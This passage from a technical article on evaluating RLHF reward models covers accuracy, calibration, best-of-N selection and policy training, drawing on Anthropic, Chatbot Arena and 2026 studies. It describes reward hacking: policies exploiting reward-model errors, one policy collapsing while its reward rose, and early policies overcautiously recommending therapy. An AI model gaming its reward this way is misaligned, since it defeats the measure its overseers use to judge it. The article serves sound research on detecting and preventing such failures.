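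6. Fit a temperature for each model on separate pairs, and record the signed gap between confidence and accuracy as well as the calibration error. Fit it again for the target model, even if the smaller models agreed.

The amount of compute saved depends on the size of the target model. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, training ten candidates at 70 billion parameters takes 700 units, one for each billion parameters in each run. Training each candidate four times at 0.6 billion and once at 8 billion, then training the best three at 70 billion, takes 314. For a target of 8 billion parameters, with 1.7 billion as the middle size, the same procedure takes 65 units instead of 80, so training every candidate at full size may be the simpler choice.

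## What the metrics predict when a policy is trained on the reward

Developers measure accuracy and calibration on responses that already exist. Training then pushes the policy towards responses with higher scores, and the reward model may be much less reliable on those.

### Responses that the test set doesn't contain

Even best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy, favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution and a mean of zero. The reward model then ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The best of 16 responses by score is on average 2.5 points above the mean score, but its quality is only 1.25 points above the mean quality, because the other half of the difference in score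 is error.

If a reward model's scores are twice as large as they should be, halving them all would correct the predicted gain from best-of-N sampling without changing which response wins. Well-scaled scores can predict this gain as long as the model's errors follow the same pattern as on the test pairs.

Training a policy can break that condition. Suppose the starting policy writes one kind of bad response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 5 points above all other responses, which have equal scores. A test set of 2,000 pairs has a 67% chance of containing no such response. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the formula for the ideal policy, the odds of the bad response rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the trained policy would write it 69% of the time.

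*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder version of this when reward models were used to choose among up to 32 responses. On Python programming problems, many reward models selected worse programs when they had more to choose from. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct program, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores very highly.

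### Anthropic's evidence from 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives early evidence of this problem. Accuracy dropped from 74% to 70% and then 67% as the policies improved. It also dropped when the team kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised the threshold.

Bai and colleagues say this happens because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. The small margins alone wouldn't indicate bad calibration, since a calibrated model should be right less often when its margins are small. Plotting accuracy against margin for the high-scoring pairs would show whether anything else was wrong.

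To look for overfitting during policy training, the team split its preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other scored the same policy's responses without influencing its training. Their average scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward gave higher average scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent progress came from errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust to this overfitting. The method can miss errors that both models share, such as high scores for responses with broken links.

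Crowdworkers also compared policies from different stages of training. They preferred the later ones, but less often than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the conversations in training differed from those in the crowdworkers' tests. In training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation produced by other models, whereas in the tests the policies being compared wrote every reply. When the reward model scored the responses from the tests, its predictions came considerably closer to the crowdworkers' choices. Counting only which response scored higher, and not by how much, made little further difference, which suggests that a wrong score scale was not the main problem.

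Earlier in the project, too much harmlessness training led many policies to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of those in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still within the usual range. Crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful response in each pair, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like.

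To address this, the team collected new comparisons from the latest policies and retrained the reward model about once a week. A controlled experiment supports this approach. The team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest policy's responses, and another on the same number divided equally among the earliest policy, rejection sampling and trained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

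### Why calibrated margins may not add up

Bai and colleagues suggest another reason for the inflated predictions. Suppose response A beats B by a margin of 2, B beats C by a margin of 2, and both margins are well calibrated. A's score is then 4 higher than C's, which implies a 98% chance that A beats C. Bai and colleagues expect that the true chance is usually lower.

Occasional annotator errors are enough to cause this. If 5% of labels are flipped, a response that wins 88% of comparisons (a margin of 2) would win 92% without the errors (a margin of 2.5). Two such steps add up to a margin of 5 and a win rate of 99.3%. With the errors included, that win rate falls to 94%, which is a margin of 2.8 instead of the 4 obtained by adding the two observed margins. The effect would be the same if a fixed 5% of annotators had the opposite taste.

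On the Elo scale that Anthropic used, one unit of margin equals about 174 points, so the predicted lead here would be about 700 points and the observed lead about 490. Comparing the trained policy directly with the starting one can reveal this overestimate. A test set in which most pairs come from similar policies has too few large margins to reveal it.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts the quality of a trained policy. They took 8,000 prompts, drew 16 responses to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and scored them with nine reward models. For each prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random lower-ranked response became the rejected one. The team then trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model during training.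 Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes.

The table shows each policy's Arena score, which has a margin of error of about 10 points. It also shows how often the reward model scored a correct response higher than an incorrect one on five tests with checkable answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the policy |
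|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (Llama before training) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no improvement. The best policy leads the worst by 44 points, so it wins about 56% of the votes between them.

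Pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena best predicted the Arena scores in the table, with a correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy on checkable answers had a correlation of about 0.6 with the same scores. The earlier votes had an advantage because they came from the same website and probably reflected similar tastes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on the earlier votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted the scores as well as before.

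Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories, such as maths or coding, correlated somewhat more strongly with the quality of the trained policy than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained on it.

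Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. Frick and colleagues chose popular models that did well on that benchmark, so the differences among their scores were small, and some may have reflected tuning to the benchmark. The correlation doesn't mean that a low RewardBench score generally predicts better results.

### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues found a stronger relationship for best-of-N sampling. They used one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt, and had each of 113 reward models select the best. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the selected responses' average score on seven tests, which included maths, coding and factual questions. A high correlation was likely because the reward models varied widely in quality and RewardBench 2, like best-of-N sampling, requires them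 to find the best of several responses.

The results for reinforcement learning were different. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models, using the common algorithm PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar data reached 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level as DPO. Only the worst reward models clearly limited its improvement, so the benchmark was useful for ruling out poor reward models but not for choosing the best one.

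Some high-scoring reward models also produced poor policies when the reward model and policy started from different models, even within the Llama family, or were trained on different prompts. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the performance gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

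The reward model and the policy don't seem to need a shared origin for every training method. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward improved the Llama policy by 26 points, even though it comes from a different model family. This may be because DPO used a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, while PPO keeps generating new ones and so has more chances to produce responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

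### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied language-model judges that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising.

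The judges differed in how often they made the correct choice for a bad reason. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic, but a judge might choose it because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

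Lai and colleagues define a fidelity score that counts a pair only if both the choice and the reason are right. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with policy quality was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. These figures come from only seven judges, and RRM-32B has a large influence on them. The correlations below are recalculated from the published scores without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, seven judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
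|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy predicts policy quality fairly well for the other six judges, though less well than the fidelity score does. It did not predict the one collapse, which is the outcome a developer would most want to foresee. Because the data include only one collapse, it is hard to know whether the fidelity score would predict another.

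Two of the six remaining judges were also trained to give reasons that match reference explanations, and they produced the two best policies. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them. The method doesn't apply directly to reward models that output only a number, although they can also prefer the right response for the wrong reason, such as its length.

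### Testing on the policy's own prompts

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four small policies (1 to 3 billion parameters) with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. The rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

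Those correlations use accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive, which agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar prompts can make a good reward model fail. But ArmoRM both labelled the training-set examples and measured the policies' improvement, which may have given those examples an advantage over a benchmark with independent labels. The general pattern was similar with a different reward model as the standard, or a GPT model as the judge.

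The correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* are also low, at 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. They come from six reward models and a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* reports narrow margins of error for each model's accuracy, but the correlations are still uncertain because there are so few models.

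*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) found a weak positive relationship in synthetic experiments between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Policies trained with reward models of similar accuracy could differ considerably in quality.

| Source | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|---|
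| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N sampling | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best-of-N sampling | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |

The correlations tend to be lower for reinforcement learning, as one would expect if policies move away from the responses in the test set. The studies also differ in how they measure quality and how much their reward models vary, so the training method isn't the only possible explanation.

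### The spread of scores

Two reward models can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy at very different speeds. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, which treats each response as a separate option, one small training step raises a response's score inside the policy (its logit) in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. If all the rewards are close to the average, the policy hardly changes.

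Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses with true qualities of 1, 0 and −1. The last column shows how fast true quality rises at the start of training, relative to training on reward model A.

| Reward model | Scores | Pairwise accuracy | Initial improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 100% | 1 |
| B | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 100% | 0.01 |
| C | 1, −0.2, 0 | 67% | 0.5 |

Model C gets one of the three pairs wrong but improves the policy 50 times as fast as model B. As Shang and colleagues explain, Razin and colleagues established more generally in 2025 that when the scores of a policy's responses have low variance, the training objective is nearly flat and the policy improves slowly, even if the reward model is accurate.

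Multiplying all of B's scores by 100 would solve its problem. But no single multiplier would fix a reward model that clearly separates the responses of 20 different chatbots in a benchmark but gives almost equal scores to everything that one policy writes. The variance of the scores therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a developer has to measure it on several responses to the same prompt from the policy about to be trained. Small differences in score aren't always a fault, because people may have no preference between those responses.

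### Ranking errors that do no harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but Shang and colleagues show that some have almost no effect on training. Suppose a policy's average reward for a prompt is 0.5, and the reward model gives a good response 0.1 and a worse one 0.2. The order is wrong, but training usually makes both responses less likely, since both are below average. The mistake matters more if the good response is the best one the policy could write, because the policy is then less likely to learn it.

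Mistakes on very rare responses can also be harmless, since each response affects a training step in proportion to its probability. Shang and colleagues' result covers a limited amount of training, and a response must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer for their guarantee to hold. The earlier example, in which a bad response grew from one in 10,000 to 69%, is consistent with this because it describes the ideal end point of training.

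Some errors even speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. With the correct rewards, the formula gives a push of $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$ to the best response and $0.2 \times 1.42 = 0.284$ to the mediocre one. The policy moves mostly towards the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the best response gets a positive push.

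Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. They also found a similar effect in a language model that had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following one of them could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could lead it to learn both. Partial rewards worked better in some other cases, so neither kind of reward is always better.

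To use these results in evaluation, Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy. For a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it counts the reward model as right if

$$r(y^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\ \bar r\}.$$

This metric doesn't count a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though even its correlations with improvement were below 0.4. Choosing the reward model that did best on this metric also usually lost less of the possible improvement. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help. The metric requires sampling from the policy, but this takes little compute compared with training.

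### Does better calibration give better policies?

The experiments above provide little evidence on whether a lower ECE leads to a better policy. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the training pairs depended only on how each reward model ranked the 16 responses. Dividing all of a model's scores by a temperature would have changed its ECE without changing the training pairs. It also wouldn't change which response best-of-N sampling selects. Frick and colleagues report a Brier score, but it measures confidence in the ranking of 20 chatbots, not in individual preference pairs.

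Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether the distances between reward scores matter. Anthropic's reward model overestimated how much people would like later policies, and counting only which response scored higher, not by how much, barely changed the overestimate. A better score scale would therefore probably not have made those predictions much more accurate. But Wang, Nagpal and colleagues got better policies by training on the logarithm of the probability of beating a reference response than by training on the raw score. Both put the responses in the same order, so the distances between scores can affect the resulting policy.

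The transformed reward is not a calibrated Bradley–Terry score, because it almost removes the differences between responses that nearly always beat the reference. The reward that best predicts people's choices is not necessarily the best one for training. Calibration is still useful before the transformation, because it makes the estimated probability of beating the reference accurate.

A lower ECE could slow training. If an overconfident reward model's scores are twice as large as they should be, correcting them halves the variation in reward that the policy learns from. At the same learning rate and penalty, the policy would then improve more slowly, at least at first. A developer could compensate by changing those settings, so a comparison that keeps them fixed would mix the effect of calibration with that of a weaker reward. Shang and colleagues also describe "beneficial" errors, where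 correcting the score of a mediocre response can delay learning the best one.

A direct test would start with one reward model and create several versions that rank the responses to each prompt in the same way. One version could double all the scores, another could use different temperatures for different kinds of prompt, and a third could stretch only the large margins. Researchers would tune the learning rate and the penalty separately for each version, train a policy on it and ask people to compare the results. Doubling all the scores should make little difference after tuning. If the other two versions produced worse policies, it would be worth measuring calibration within each kind of prompt and at large margins before training, since a single ECE for the whole test set could miss both problems.
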